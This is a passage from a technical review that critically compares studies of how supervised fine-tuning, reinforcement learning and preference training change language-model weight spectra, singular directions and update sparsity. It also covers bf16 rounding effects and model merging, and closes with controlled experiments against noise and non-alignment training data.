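As a control, He and Cao inserted singular values from Qwen2.5-1.5B instead, and accuracy fell to zero on every benchmark. They take this as evidence that the model depends on the particular spectrum its own pretraining produced. The control is weak, though, because the inserted values were also about a third too small overall. Shrinking every matrix that much might make a model fail whatever the shape of its spectra.

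### Matched rotations

He and Cao's other main finding concerns the singular directions. Let U₀ and V₀ hold the output and input directions of a pretrained matrix, and U₊ and V₊ those of the post-trained one. The matrices Q₁ = U₀ᵀU₊ and Q₂ = V₀ᵀV₊ then describe how each set turned. In the post-trained models the two were nearly equal, which gives the approximation

W₊ ≈ α (U₀Q) Σ₀ (V₀Q)ᵀ,

with one scale factor α and one rotation Q for both sides.

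They measure the mismatch as ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂ − I‖_F / n, where I is the identity matrix and n is the number of directions. Because of the division by n, even two unrelated rotations score only about √(2/n), or 0.022 for n = 4,096, so a score is useful only in comparison with another. The post-trained models scored well below the pair of models with different pretraining.

The same pattern appeared in six more pairs, four of which involved reinforcement learning. It also appeared at every checkpoint when He and Cao themselves fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B for five passes over a small set of worked reasoning examples.

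Matched rotations sound like a special property of post-training, but small updates tend to produce them anyway. Write the update in the pretrained frame as P, as before. For a small update, standard perturbation theory gives two quantities for each pair of directions i and j, ignoring signs:

- average turn of the two sides: (Pᵢⱼ + Pⱼᵢ) / 2(σᵢ − σⱼ)
- difference between the two turns: (Pᵢⱼ − Pⱼᵢ) / (σᵢ + σⱼ)

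The average turn is divided by the gap between the two singular values, so it can be large even when the update is tiny. The difference between the left and right turns is divided by the sum of the two values, so it stays small unless both are very small. A large weight matrix has thousands of singular values close together, so almost any small update will turn many of its singular vectors through large angles, with the left and right vectors turning in nearly the same way.

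A small update can turn a matrix's singular directions by a large angle without changing its singular values. Suppose training changes a matrix with rows (10, 0) and (0, 9.9) into one with rows (9.95, 0.05) and (0.05, 9.95). The update has 0.7% of the original matrix's norm, and the singular values are still exactly 10 and 9.9, but the input and output directions have both turned by 45 degrees.

More general results support this. *Geometric and Spectral Alignment for Deep Neural Network II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a layer stays close to its starting point and the update does not mix directions of very different strength, the layer's two rotations must be nearly the same. *CORA* (2026), a paper on low-rank adapters, restates a related theorem. Under certain stability assumptions, among all weight matrices that achieve a given task, the one closest to the pretrained matrix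 turns both sides by the same rotation.

He and Cao therefore needed to compare against a random update of the same size. Their control pair could not serve this purpose, because its singular values differ by about a third and its weights must differ by at least a corresponding amount. Even that pair showed a faint matching, which they took as a sign that coordinated rotation is a basic feature of training.

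### Breaking the match

He and Cao also tested whether the models depend on the match between the two sides' rotations. In the attention matrices of post-trained models, they restored the pretrained directions on one side only. The models produced nonsense and scored 0% on all four benchmarks. When He and Cao then applied the rotation measured on the untouched side to the reset side, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct recovered to 84.5% on GSM8K, close to its original 85.1%, and to 41.3% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, against 48.0% originally.

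The recovery is good evidence that the two rotations nearly agree, but the agreement has limits. He and Cao had to treat attention and feed-forward matrices in separate experiments to stop errors from building up, and one version of the distilled 14B model still collapsed.

They read the collapse as evidence that the shared rotation encodes what the model learned in post-training. The two-by-two example suggests a simpler explanation. Before and after its tiny update, that matrix sends the input (1, 0) to almost the same place, (10, 0) and (9.95, 0.05). Resetting only the input directions changes the output to (7.07, 7.07). The test distorts a matrix that training had barely changed, because it connects each input direction to the wrong output. A random update that taught the model nothing could lead to the same collapse.

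### From preserved structure to pretrained abilities

Based on their approximation, He and Cao argue more broadly that if post-training only rescales and rotates directions that pretraining built, then the quality of the pretraining data limits what a model can do, and post-training brings out that potential. They add that different post-training methods have essentially equivalent effects on the weights.

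The approximation does not support such a strong conclusion. In a 4096×4096 matrix, a free rotation Q has 4,096 × 4,095 / 2, or about 8.4 million, adjustable numbers, about half as many as the matrix has entries. Adjusting them can give a model a great deal of new behaviour without changing the shape of any spectrum. Two models that both fit the formula may also have very different rotations and therefore compute different things.

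The formula also doesn't prove that post-training stays within the space of pretrained directions. Every update to a square matrix stays within that space. For rectangular matrices, He and Cao assume in their proof that Q₂ is exactly a rotation, which already means that the input directions span the same space as before. Qi and colleagues found that a substantial part of real updates to rectangular matrices can lie outside that space.

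Released models keep the shape of their base models' weight spectra, and, as He and Cao also report, the strongest directions turn least. This supports the narrow claim that post-training leaves the most prominent pretrained structure in place.

### Amplified top values in LLaMA3-8B

Si, Yang and colleagues (2025) found nearly the opposite in *Weight Spectra Induced Efficient Model Adaptation*. They fine-tuned all the weights of LLaMA3-8B on Commonsense170K, which combines the training sets of eight commonsense question-answering benchmarks. They plotted the spectra of query, key, value, up and down matrices from randomly chosen layers before and after fine-tuning. The largest singular values had grown, while the rest of each spectrum had barely changed.

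Si and colleagues also measured the cosine between each direction before fine-tuning and the direction of the same rank afterwards. The old and new directions were almost at right angles near the top of the spectrum and very similar further down. The researchers conclude that fine-tuning writes new knowledge into a few dominant directions and leaves the rest alone.

One would expect the reverse, because strong, well-separated directions are the hardest to turn. Comparing directions by rank may have created part of the pattern. Suppose training strengthens only the 20th direction until it becomes the strongest. The 19 directions that were above it each drop one place. The cosine between directions of the same rank is then 0 for the top 20 and 1 for the rest, and each of the top 20 singular values is at least as large as the value previously at that rank. This reproduces both of Si and colleagues'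 findings, although no direction has turned. Principal angles between the spaces spanned by the top 20 directions before and after training would show whether this had happened, because they would all be zero.

The paper presents its evidence as plots. It gives no number for how much the top values grew and no settings for the full fine-tuning run, so readers cannot tell how large the update was.

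### Stable directions in smaller models

In *Pretraining Induces a Reusable Spectral Basis for Downstream Task Adaptation*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined many more models, but their language models are mostly encoders such as BERT and DeBERTa, which classify text rather than hold conversations. Developers had fine-tuned 18 of them on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. The study also covers 14 image models fine-tuned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

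The 30 strongest directions stayed closely aligned with the pretrained ones, but alignment was weaker for lower-ranked directions and in deeper layers. This agrees with He and Cao and contradicts Si and colleagues. In BERT, replacing fine-tuned directions with pretrained ones reduced accuracy only slightly, whereas replacing them with random ones reduced it severely. Swapping the top 30 directions between models fine-tuned for different tasks was also mostly harmless. Yu and colleagues conclude that pretraining creates a set of directions that models can reuse for many tasks.

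A simpler explanation for the stability, from their own analysis, is that most updates were small. The smaller the update's largest singular value was relative to the pretrained matrix's, the less the top direction turned. In a few models the update was large but the direction barely turned, because the update lay along it. These cases are better evidence of reuse than the small updates, since a random update of that size would have turned the direction.

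Yu and colleagues argue that how stable the directions are also depends on whether the task is meaningful. They fine-tuned a small image model on the same pictures with either correct or shuffled labels, and the directions turned much faster with shuffled labels. But memorising random labels probably also requires a larger update, so the experiment does not show whether the faster turning came from the meaningless task or the size of the update. Across all their models, they found no consistent relation between the stability of the directions and accuracy on the new task.

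Two experiments that trained only part of the spectrum do not suggest that learning has to happen at the top. Yu and colleagues froze DeBERTa's singular directions and trained only the connections among the 300 strongest, in the feed-forward matrices of the last two layers. The model averaged 86.7 on GLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, against 88.3 with full fine-tuning. When they used a block of 200 directions instead, scores differed only modestly between blocks from the top, middle and bottom of the spectrum. Si and colleagues' own training method averaged 89.5 on GLUE when aimed at the top directions and 89.1 when aimed at the bottom ones.

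### Why the reports can coexist

Studies can describe similar data as "unchanged", "uniformly scaled" or "amplified at the top", because common measures respond very differently to these changes. Three hypothetical changes to the spectrum of the earlier 4096×4096 matrix, whose stable rank is 614, illustrate this. The cosine here is that of the angle between the lists of singular values before and after each change, treated as vectors.

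| Change in the spectrum | Cosine | Drift | Average factor | Standard deviation of factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All values fall by 0.1% | 1 | 0.1% | 0.999 | 0 |
| All values fall by 10% | 1 | 10% | 0.900 | 0 |
| Only the largest rises, by 30% | 0.99993 | 1.2% | 1.0001 | 0.005 |

Uniform scaling of any size leaves the cosine unchanged, because multiplying a vector by a constant does not change its direction. Growth in the largest singular value alone also has almost no effect on the cosine, since that value holds only 1/614 of the energy. In this matrix, it would have to rise by about 35% before the cosine fell below 0.9999. Qi and colleagues report a cosine above 0.9999 for every training step they examined, which is therefore compatible with all three descriptions. They also note that the larger changes in singular values looked like near-uniform scaling.

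Differences in measurement do not fully explain the discrepancy. He and Cao's figures for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct are precise enough to rule out much growth at the top of its feed-forward spectra. A 2% rise in the largest singular value of each matrix, with the others unchanged, would account for the entire standard deviation of 0.0003 that they found. The rise that Si and colleagues saw on a plot was probably larger. The base models are closely related, so the difference more likely comes from the training than from them.

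How the update is spread across directions matters here as much as its size, because a diffuse update hardly moves the top singular values. Training on eight question-answering benchmarks may push the weights repeatedly in the same few directions, whereas a broad mixture of instructions would spread the change across more of them. This would explain the result for LLaMA3-8B, but Si and colleagues do not test it.

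Yu and colleagues found both stable and strongly amplified spectra among models fine-tuned on the same task. In the last feed-forward block of most of their image models, the spectrum drifted by about 3% or less. The main exceptions were models first trained to match images with captions. In one of these, ConvNeXt-Base, the largest singular values of the two feed-forward matrices rose by 81% and 84%, and in a larger model from the same family, one rose by 97%. The weakest tenth of the singular values in one of ConvNeXt-Base's matrices also grew, more than sevenfold on average. Yu and colleagues suggest that these models changed more because moving from captions to classification was a bigger shift than moving from one set of image labels to another.

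Together, the studies indicate that when post-training makes a small, diffuse change to the weights, the spectrum keeps its shape and the strongest directions stay in place, but a larger or more concentrated change can alter both.

### What released pairs cannot separate

Comparing released models takes little compute and covers the systems that people use, but the two models in a pair usually differ in several ways. The instruction-tuned and distilled versions of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B came from different companies, which used different data and training recipes, so the weights alone are not enough to attribute any property of their spectra to one of these differences.

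Labels for the training method can also mislead. He and Cao list Google's Gemma-2-2b-it among their models trained by SFT, although they write that Google followed SFT with RLHF and then averaged the models from each stage. The model's weights therefore cannot show the effect of SFT alone.

Released models are also a selected group, because developers publish the versions that worked and discard runs that overfitted or left the model refusing too much. Detecting over-constrained training requires knowing whether failed runs look different, and finding the same pattern in every successful release doesn't show that.

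Some pairs isolate one stage of post-training. He and Cao include a maths model and a translation model whose starting points had already gone through earlier post-training, so these comparisons mainly cover the later reinforcement learning. Preference training is less well represented. Qi and colleagues include one DPO step, from the Zephyr family of chat models, and its spectrum passed the same cosine test as all the others. That test can detect so little that the result is almost no evidence of how preference training changes the weights.

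*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?*, a behavioural study by Sun, Conmy and Engels, tracks how the values expressed by Olmo-3-7B-Instruct changed during post-training. Safety-related values became stronger during SFT and weaker during DPO. Comparing only the base model with the final release would merge these opposing changes into one update, which suggests that the stages need to be analysed separately.

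## Supervised fine-tuning compared with reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning seems to leave most of a model's weights unchanged, while SFT changes most of them. In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared ten released models with the checkpoints where their reinforcement learning began. Between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged, compared with only 6% to 15% in the SFT stages they examined. They count DPO and similar preference methods as reinforcement learning, and six of the ten models were trained with those methods.

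These sparse updates had nearly full rank, averaging more than 99% of the maximum in the four models for which Mukherjee and colleagues give figures. Sparse matrices often have high rank. A 4096×4096 matrix with nonzero entries all along its diagonal and nowhere else has values in only 0.02% of its positions, but its rank is 4,096. Changes scattered over 5% to 30% of a matrix will almost always give full rank too, whatever caused them.

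The researchers then repeated two of the training runs but froze every weight that had not changed the first time. The new models scored 1.6 and 2.4 points higher on average than the originals, so training evidently did not need to update the frozen weights. Every weight also ended within 0.0001 of its value in the first run, but two runs of a few hundred steps from the same start will usually agree that closely whatever they learn, because a typical step in reinforcement learning moves a weight by only about 0.000001.

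### Counting the weights that stay the same

Most released models store their weights in bf16, a 16-bit number format with two or three significant digits. Neighbouring bf16 numbers are 0.4% to 0.8% apart, so rounding erases any change smaller than about 0.2% to 0.4% of a weight.

Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001. By that test, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 counts as unchanged. Zhu and colleagues used a relative test that is equivalent to checking whether the stored bf16 numbers are identical. In *Sparsity Curse*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) applied the fixed tolerance to two models that Zhu's group had also examined, and counted 77% of the weights as unchanged in DeepScaleR-1.5B and 70% in DeepCoder-1.5B. The stricter relative test gives much lower figures for the same models, 54% and 46%.

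The contrast with SFT survives the stricter test:

| Starting model | Training | Weights unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | SFT (DeepSeek's distillation) | 2.8% |
| DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | RLVR, five runs | 36.3–53.8% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | SFT | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | RLVR, two runs | 79.7–79.9% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | SFT | 18.8% |
| Qwen3-14B-Base | RLVR | 68.3% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | RLVR | 91.7% |

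### Similar positions in every run

Zhu and colleagues also compared which weights changed in the five RLVR runs on the distilled 1.5B model. The runs used different data and several algorithms. For each pair of runs, the researchers divided the number of weights that changed in both by the number that changed in at least one. In the thirteenth layer, this overlap was between 0.55 and 0.60 for all seven matrix types, compared with 0.37 to 0.47 expected by chance. The changed weights formed stripes along the rows of the query, key and value matrices and along the columns of the output matrix. In a training run that the researchers did themselves, the stripes appeared early and stayed in place as more weights changed.

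They conclude that the pretrained model steers reinforcement learning towards particular regions of its weights. Rounding could also explain some of the overlap between runs, because a small weight needs only a small update before its stored value changes. Small weights will therefore tend to change in every run, whereas the chance figure assumes that all weights are equally likely to change.

To test their explanation, they altered some layers of Qwen3-4B-Base without changing what the model computes. In each attention head (one of several parallel units in an attention layer), they rotated the vectors that the value matrix produces and cancelled this with the opposite rotation in the output matrix. In one layer they also shuffled the heads. They then ran reinforcement learning on the altered model and compared the positions of the weights that changed with those from a run on the original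 model. The overlap fell to chance in the altered layers and stayed high in the others.

This shows that the pattern depends on how the weights are written down and not only on the function they compute. It is weaker evidence about spectra, because rotating a matrix leaves its singular values unchanged, so the experiment destroyed the pattern without altering the spectrum. The rotation also changed which individual weights were small, and therefore which weights' updates were most likely to survive rounding. Shuffling the heads is even less informative. Unless the positions are mapped back before they are compared, the overlap would fall even if training did the same thing to every head.

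Their spectral comparison covers an SFT stage followed by RLVR on Qwen3-8B, the long RLVR run on the 1.5B model, and separate SFT and RLVR runs on Qwen3-14B-Base. In each case, reinforcement learning left the singular values almost unchanged and turned the strongest directions only slightly, while SFT changed both much more. The 14B pair is the most useful because both models started from the same weights and reached similar maths scores, so the smaller change under reinforcement learning does not simply reflect the model learning less maths.

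### The three gates

Zhu and colleagues explain these findings with three "gates" through which each update passes.

The first gate limits the size of a step. Reinforcement learning trains on the model's own answers, whereas the text that SFT imitates may be far from anything the model would write. A sufficiently small reinforcement learning step provably moves the model, in KL divergence, by at most about the distance to an ideal target, which is the old distribution reweighted by reward. Even without a KL penalty, common algorithms limit the step by clipping the ratio between a token's new and old probability.

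A limit on the KL divergence then becomes a limit on the weights:

‖Δ‖ ≤ √(2K/μ)

Here Δ is the change in the weights, K is the largest KL divergence allowed in one step, and μ measures how strongly the model's output responds to changes in the least sensitive direction of the update. With K = 0.0002 and μ = 1, the weights can move by at most 0.02. With μ = 0.0001, the limit is 2. Large networks have many directions that hardly affect the output, so the limit may be very loose. It also applies to only one step, and real runs take hundreds or thousands. Mukherjee and colleagues found that 69.8% of the weights stayed unchanged with a KL penalty and 68.8% without one, so the penalty made almost no difference to sparsity. That result is compatible with clipping limiting the change, but also with no important limit at all.

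The second gate determines the direction of the step. Pretraining gives the weight matrices a few strong directions in which small changes alter the model's behaviour sharply, so a step that is allowed to change behaviour only slightly should avoid them. Measuring this sensitivity directly would take too much computation, so Zhu and colleagues instead rebuilt each matrix from its top singular directions alone and took the largest entries of the result, which they call principal weights. Reinforcement learning changed principal weights less often than chance would predict, and weights of small magnitude more often.

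Rounding would produce both results, because principal weights tend to be large and a large weight needs a larger update before its rounded value changes. It would also explain why the overlap fell further when the researchers excluded small principal weights. They found better support for their explanation by training only some of the weights. When they updated the small and non-principal ones, about 70% of the total, training followed nearly the same course as usual and reached comparable accuracy. Updating only the half with the highest principal scores worked worst. But rounding also hides changes to those weights the longest, so separating the two explanations would require repeating the experiment with 32-bit weights.

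The third gate is rounding. At each step, Adam, the usual optimiser, moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, which is often 0.000001 in RLVR. Near 0.02, bf16 numbers are 0.00012 apart, so a weight has to move by 0.00006 before its stored value changes. That takes 61 steps in the same direction. If the steps were randomly up or down, 300 of them would typically move the weight by 0.000017, and 3,000 by 0.000055. Longer runs should therefore look less sparse. The two runs in the table with the fewest unchanged weights, at 36% and 38%, are versions of ProRL, which trained for over 3,000 steps. But run length doesn't fully explain the differences in sparsity, since DeepSeek-R1-Zero still had 86% of its weights unchanged, by the looser test, after about 8,000 steps.

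### What rounding hides

Zhu and colleagues think rounding exaggerates the pattern but does not cause it. Their training software keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights, so small changes add up instead of vanishing. When they raised the learning rate, most of the sparsity disappeared.

Later measurements give rounding a larger role. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (Miahi and Belilovsky, 2026) studied five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families. About 99% of the gradients were nonzero at each step, yet about 99% of the bf16 weights stayed the same from one step to the next. The sizes of the weights and the learning rate alone predicted that 95% to 98% would stay the same. The paper also cites an experiment in which training entirely in 32-bit numbers removed the sparsity. So in the model where Mukherjee and colleagues concluded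 that training never touched some 70% of the weights, it more likely moved nearly all of them by amounts too small for bf16 to record.

Weight changes that are lost in bf16 rounding can matter a great deal. In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) took a single optimiser step on 64 logic puzzles, and a model using the 32-bit weights went from solving 17% of them to 84%. The bf16 copy stayed at 19% for three steps. In ordinary training, the bf16 copy generates the answers the model learns from, and Gao and Gao estimate that it lags 50 to 150 steps behind the optimiser. When they used random rounding that is correct on average and computed the training loss on the same rounded copy, accuracy rose by an average of 6.1 points across 25 matched pairs of runs. *Closing the BF16-FP16 Convergence Speed Gap in RL Post-Training with Stochastic Rounding* (2026)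 also reports faster learning with random rounding.

Rounding affects spectra as well as counts. The difference between two bf16 checkpoints omits every change too small to register and enlarges many of the rest. In the example above, the rounding error can be as large as the true change. Because these errors are scattered over the whole matrix, they should make a small update look more like noise and raise its measured rank.

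### Does reinforcement learning protect the spectrum?

The second gate implies that reinforcement learning avoids changing the singular values. They could instead change little simply because the updates are small. *ISO* (Zhu, Cong and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with the same first author and Mukherjee as a co-author, tested this. It measured the share of an update's energy that changes singular values, to a first approximation, and divided it by the share expected from an update in a random direction. A value well below 1 would mean that training avoids such changes.

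For the long RLVR run on the 1.5B model, the averages for the different matrix types were between 1.02 and 1.35, so reinforcement learning changed the singular values about as much as a random update of the same size would. The paper also reports no strong extra suppression. This makes the stable spectra much weaker evidence for steering, although it doesn't explain the overlap between runs.

SFT gave values between 89 and 1,364. The change in the singular values was about 32% of the size of the SFT update but only 2% of the size of the RLVR update. A random update to a 1536×1536 matrix would give about 2.6%. Differences in update size cannot explain this contrast, because the percentages are relative to the size of each update.

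However, some of it may come from simple scaling. For example, He and Cao found near-uniform shrinkage in most matrix types of DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model. Multiplying a whole matrix by a constant changes only its singular values, so even modest uniform shrinkage produces a very high score on this measure.

Zhu, Cong and colleagues also tested whether the small spectral changes under RLVR matter. When they restored the trained model's original singular values but kept its new directions, most of the improvement remained. Keeping the new singular values and restoring the original directions did not produce comparable gains. They then trained models with the singular values fixed throughout. Under this constraint, Qwen3-4B-Base took 260 updates to reach the accuracy that ordinary training reached in 400, and it ended 2.2 points higher. Changing the spectrum is evidently unnecessary for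 these gains, although the directions alone still give each matrix millions of adjustable numbers.

### Forgetting and partial recovery

Two studies with the same first author find less difference between the methods. In *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage*, Jin, Lv and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-11B and Qwen-2.5-7B on a card game, first with SFT and then with reinforcement learning. The player must combine four cards into an equation that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all count as 10 during training. A second test counts them as 11, 12 and 13 to check whether the skill carries over.

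The singular values hardly changed in either stage. In the up matrix of the first layer, the angles between old and new singular directions were 25 to 30 degrees for the largest singular values and rose to nearly 90 for the smallest, and the curves for SFT and reinforcement learning coincided. Almost any update would turn the weak directions, so the match among the strong ones is more interesting, but two updates of similar size might produce it without having anything else in common.

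Accuracy under the changed rules peaked early in SFT and then fell, although the models kept improving at the original game. Llama's score dropped from 17.5% to 9.0%, and reinforcement learning brought it back to 15.4%. Qwen's score fell from 19.7% to 17.1% and recovered fully.

Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025), in *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, extended this work by starting reinforcement learning from many SFT checkpoints. ("OOD" means out-of-distribution, or unlike the training data.) Reinforcement learning helped Llama only from checkpoints between 420 and 1,200, where the model won roughly 40% to 80% of ordinary games. They attribute this to reinforcement learning's need for a mixture of successes and failures. Even from these checkpoints, it rarely beat the best earlier SFT checkpoint.

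They found a similar pattern when they trained Qwen-2.5-7B on public maths data and tested it on six benchmarks outside maths training. The average score fell from a peak of 55.3 during SFT to 51.1 at the end, and reinforcement learning raised it to 54.6. The average therefore recovered most of its loss, but the individual benchmarks differed widely. On the knowledge tests MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA, the final model beat the SFT peak by more than 4 points. On IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions, the score fell from 61.4 to 52.1 and recovered only to 52.3.

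To find the cause, they restored the earlier singular values while keeping the later directions, and performance hardly changed. Restoring the earlier directions while keeping the later singular values had much larger effects, particularly in Llama. They conclude that forgetting and recovery depend on rotation. But when singular values have barely moved, restoring the earlier directions undoes nearly the whole update, so the second test had to have a larger effect than the first.

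### Sparse updates and merging

Models trained with reinforcement learning can be hard to combine, even if each run changes few weights. Wu and colleagues merged models that started from the same base. Two RLVR models with 7 billion parameters scored 87.3% and 90.8% on GSM8K, but averaging their weights gave a model that scored 82.4%. Two SFT models scored 86.8% and 86.2%, and their average scored 94.2%. A merging method that keeps the more sensitive weight wherever two updates conflict raised the RLVR result to 86.6%.

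The RLVR models' updates were nearly orthogonal, and Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to this. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) uses the same property to explain why reinforcement learning on one task interferes so little with another. Near-orthogonality is not evidence for one explanation over the other, because two random vectors with millions of entries are also almost exactly orthogonal. Nearly orthogonal updates can still overlap in the way Zhu and colleagues found, since two runs can change the same weights in unrelated directions.

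The poor merging results are also somewhat puzzling. The average of two equally large updates at right angles lies closer to the base model than either parent does, yet the merged model scored below both parents and below the base model's 86.0%. Another reason for caution is that the paper reports identical scores on both maths tests for two different pairs of 1.5B models after averaging. Merging does not always fail. Zhu, Cong and colleagues combined the changes in singular directions from several RLVR models, using the base model's spectrum, and recovered the separate skills without further training.

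### Algorithm, data, learning rate or size

Whether a model was trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) or reinforcement learning (RL) is a poor predictor of how sparse the update is. By the same test, Wu and colleagues found 60% of the weights unchanged in one SFT model and only 47% in one RL model.

The source of the training data predicts sparsity better. Mukherjee and colleagues ran SFT on Qwen2.5-Math-7B using correct answers that the model had written, and 91% of the weights stayed the same. DPO left 81% unchanged in a model that had first gone through SFT on similar data, but only 7% to 8% in models that had not. They conclude that training on text the model already finds likely is the main cause of sparsity. Since they relied partly on released models, the learning rate and the length of training may also have differed.

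Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026), in *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, controlled more of these factors. They trained low-rank adapters for Qwen3-4B-Instruct with several methods on the same set of answers from a stronger model. Discarding the wrong answers, or weighting answers by reward, produced almost the same update as plain SFT, with cosine similarities of about 0.97. GRPO, a common RLVR algorithm that scores each answer relative to others for the same prompt, produced an update with a similarity to SFT's of about 0.74 when trained on these fixed answers. When the model generated its own answers during training, the similarity fell to 0.025. Changing the source of the answers therefore changed the update's direction much more than changing the loss did.

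That last update was also about ten times smaller than the SFT update and barely changed GSM8K accuracy, which went from 94.0% to 93.7%. An update consisting mostly of noise would also be nearly at right angles to the SFT update. The learning rate further complicates the comparison. The paper gives more than one value for the online GRPO run, and raising the rate tenfold during SFT made the update about three times larger and changed its direction substantially, with a cosine similarity of about 0.55 to the update at the original rate.

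Reinforcement learning becomes unstable at high learning rates, so developers use low ones; Miahi and Belilovsky saw instability above about 0.000005. This contributes to a difference in update size that can be very large. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* reports an average update norm of about 0.03 for reinforcement learning and 7.4 for SFT. Qi and colleagues saw no clear geometric difference between matched SFT and reinforcement-learning runs.

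These results suggest that low learning rates and rounding produce most of the visible sparsity, that the source of the answers strongly affects the direction of the update, and that small updates keep the spectrum stable. These patterns may not hold for every kind of reinforcement learning. *What does RL improve for Visual Reasoning?* (2026) found that in the middle and later layers of models that reason about images, reinforcement learning updates were concentrated in fewer directions than updates from the supervised training that preceded it.

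### Mostly rewards for maths and code

Nearly all the reinforcement learning in these studies rewarded correct answers in maths, code or puzzles, and little of it targeted human preferences or safety, the usual aims of alignment. Zhu and colleagues checked two versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained on preferences, one with DPO and one with the related method SimPO, and again found nearly unchanged spectra and small rotations. Neither method rewards text that the model generates during training, so the check does not cover RLHF as developers usually practise it.

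Preference training can vary widely in how much it changes a model. In the models that Mukherjee and colleagues studied, DPO alone left anywhere from 7% to 95% of the weights unchanged. Safety appears mainly as a side effect of training for something else. In the maths experiment by Jin, Luan and colleagues, the 7B model's score on a safety benchmark fell from 74.5 to 70.1 during SFT and rose to 72.9 after reinforcement learning, although neither stage trained for safety.

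## Fine-tuning compared with noise and with non-alignment data

If alignment changes a model's weights in a recognisable way, the update should differ both from random noise and from the update produced by training the same model on encyclopedia articles or program code. Most of the studies described so far made at most one of these comparisons. Altaf made both in October 2026 and found that fine-tuning updates are far from random, but that instruction and preference training do not stand out from other kinds of training.

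### Four kinds of text

Altaf fine-tuned all the weights of two small base models, Qwen2.5-0.5B and SmolLM2-360M, on four kinds of text:

- 10,000 instructions with example answers, from a cleaned version of the Alpaca dataset
- Wikipedia articles
- Python files
- the same Wikipedia articles with the words of each document in random order

The shuffled articles keep the word frequencies of real text but contain almost nothing else for a model to learn. Every run on a given model used the same optimiser settings and nearly the same number of tokens, a little under two million per pass for three passes. The weights stayed in 32-bit precision. In an earlier round with bf16 weights, 77–98% of the weights never changed, so the measured updates largely reflected rounding.

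The noise baseline is the difference between two random initialisations of the same model. The table gives each measure as a fraction of full rank, averaged over all attention and feed-forward matrices. All columns except the last are for Qwen.

| Matrix | Threshold count | Effective rank | 90% energy rank | Participation ratio | Stable rank | Stable rank, SmolLM2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT update | 0.973 | 0.816 | 0.541 | 0.381 | 0.097 | 0.025 |
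| Wikipedia update | 0.972 | 0.810 | 0.531 | 0.365 | 0.093 | 0.020 |
| Code update | 0.975 | 0.817 | 0.543 | 0.374 | 0.094 | 0.034 |
| Shuffled-words update | 0.941 | 0.745 | 0.440 | 0.202 | 0.042 | 0.009 |
| DPO update | 0.966 | 0.810 | 0.536 | 0.295 | 0.053 | – |
| DPO update, half the labels swapped | 0.967 | 0.811 | 0.537 | 0.304 | 0.055 | – |
| Pretrained weights | 0.976 | 0.846 | 0.590 | 0.537 | 0.178 | 0.140 |
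| Noise | 0.996 | 0.928 | 0.716 | 0.754 | 0.436 | 0.354 |

The Qwen SFT update has a lower rank than noise, but the size of the gap depends on how rank is measured. By the threshold count, the two look almost the same, with the update at 97% of full rank and noise at 99.6%. The gap is 2% for the threshold count, 12% for the effective rank, 25% for the energy rank, 50% for the participation ratio and 78%, or a factor of 4.5, for the stable rank.

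The SFT update has a few strong directions on top of a long tail. Its strongest direction holds 4.2% of the energy on average, against 0.6% for noise, so more than 95% lies in other directions. The top direction does not explain the whole gap in stable rank, because without it the update still has a stable rank of 0.126, against 0.440 for noise.

On average, the updates are also more concentrated than the pretrained weights. This comparison is a harder test because training has already shaped those weights. The exception is Qwen's down matrices, where the SFT update and the weights are about equally concentrated.

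### Instruction data does not stand out

On Qwen, the stable ranks for instructions, Wikipedia and code differ by less than 0.005, and the 95% interval for each difference includes zero. But on SmolLM2, Wikipedia gives the most concentrated update, followed by instructions and then code. These differences are much larger than the variation between runs. Repeating each run with a new seed and a new sample of data changed its stable rank by at most 0.0003.

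The runs differed in more than their training data. Python files are long, so the code runs took about 700 optimiser steps, compared with about 1,850 for the instruction runs. When Altaf trained on code for as many steps as on instructions, the stable rank of the code update rose to 0.114 on Qwen and 0.042 on SmolLM2, further from the SFT value in both models. But this used about 2.6 times as many tokens, and no single code run can match the instruction run in both steps and tokens. The SFT runs also computed the loss only on the answers, while the others computed it on every token.

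The shuffled articles produced the most concentrated update in both models, with 9% of the energy in one direction on Qwen and 21% on SmolLM2. A low stable rank therefore does not show that a model learned something specific and useful. Altaf tested whether this update mainly pushes the model towards frequent words, but the strongest directions of the instruction and code updates also line up with word frequency in the later layers, so the result remains unexplained.

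Two updates of the same shape can still point in different directions. To check this, Altaf measured the overlap between the 16 strongest output directions of pairs of updates:

| Pair of updates | Qwen2.5-0.5B | SmolLM2-360M |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind of text, different seed and sample | 0.26–0.32 | 0.34–0.51 |
| Two different kinds among instructions, Wikipedia and code | 0.20–0.22 | 0.12–0.13 |
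| Wikipedia and shuffled Wikipedia | 0.21 | 0.18 |
| SFT update and random directions | 0.04 | 0.02 |

The training text affects the directions of a weight update more than the shape of its spectrum. Even so, instruction tuning shares far more of its strongest directions with training on Wikipedia or Python than expected by chance, so these shared directions are not specific to alignment.

### Preference training with scrambled labels

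For preference training, Altaf started from the Qwen SFT model and ran DPO on 10,000 pairs of answers from the UltraFeedback dataset. A control run used the same pairs but swapped the preferred and rejected answers in a random half, which left no overall preference to learn. On about 190 held-out pairs, the DPO model favoured the preferred answer 65% of the time, a second DPO run did so 74% of the time, and the control was at chance, with 51%.

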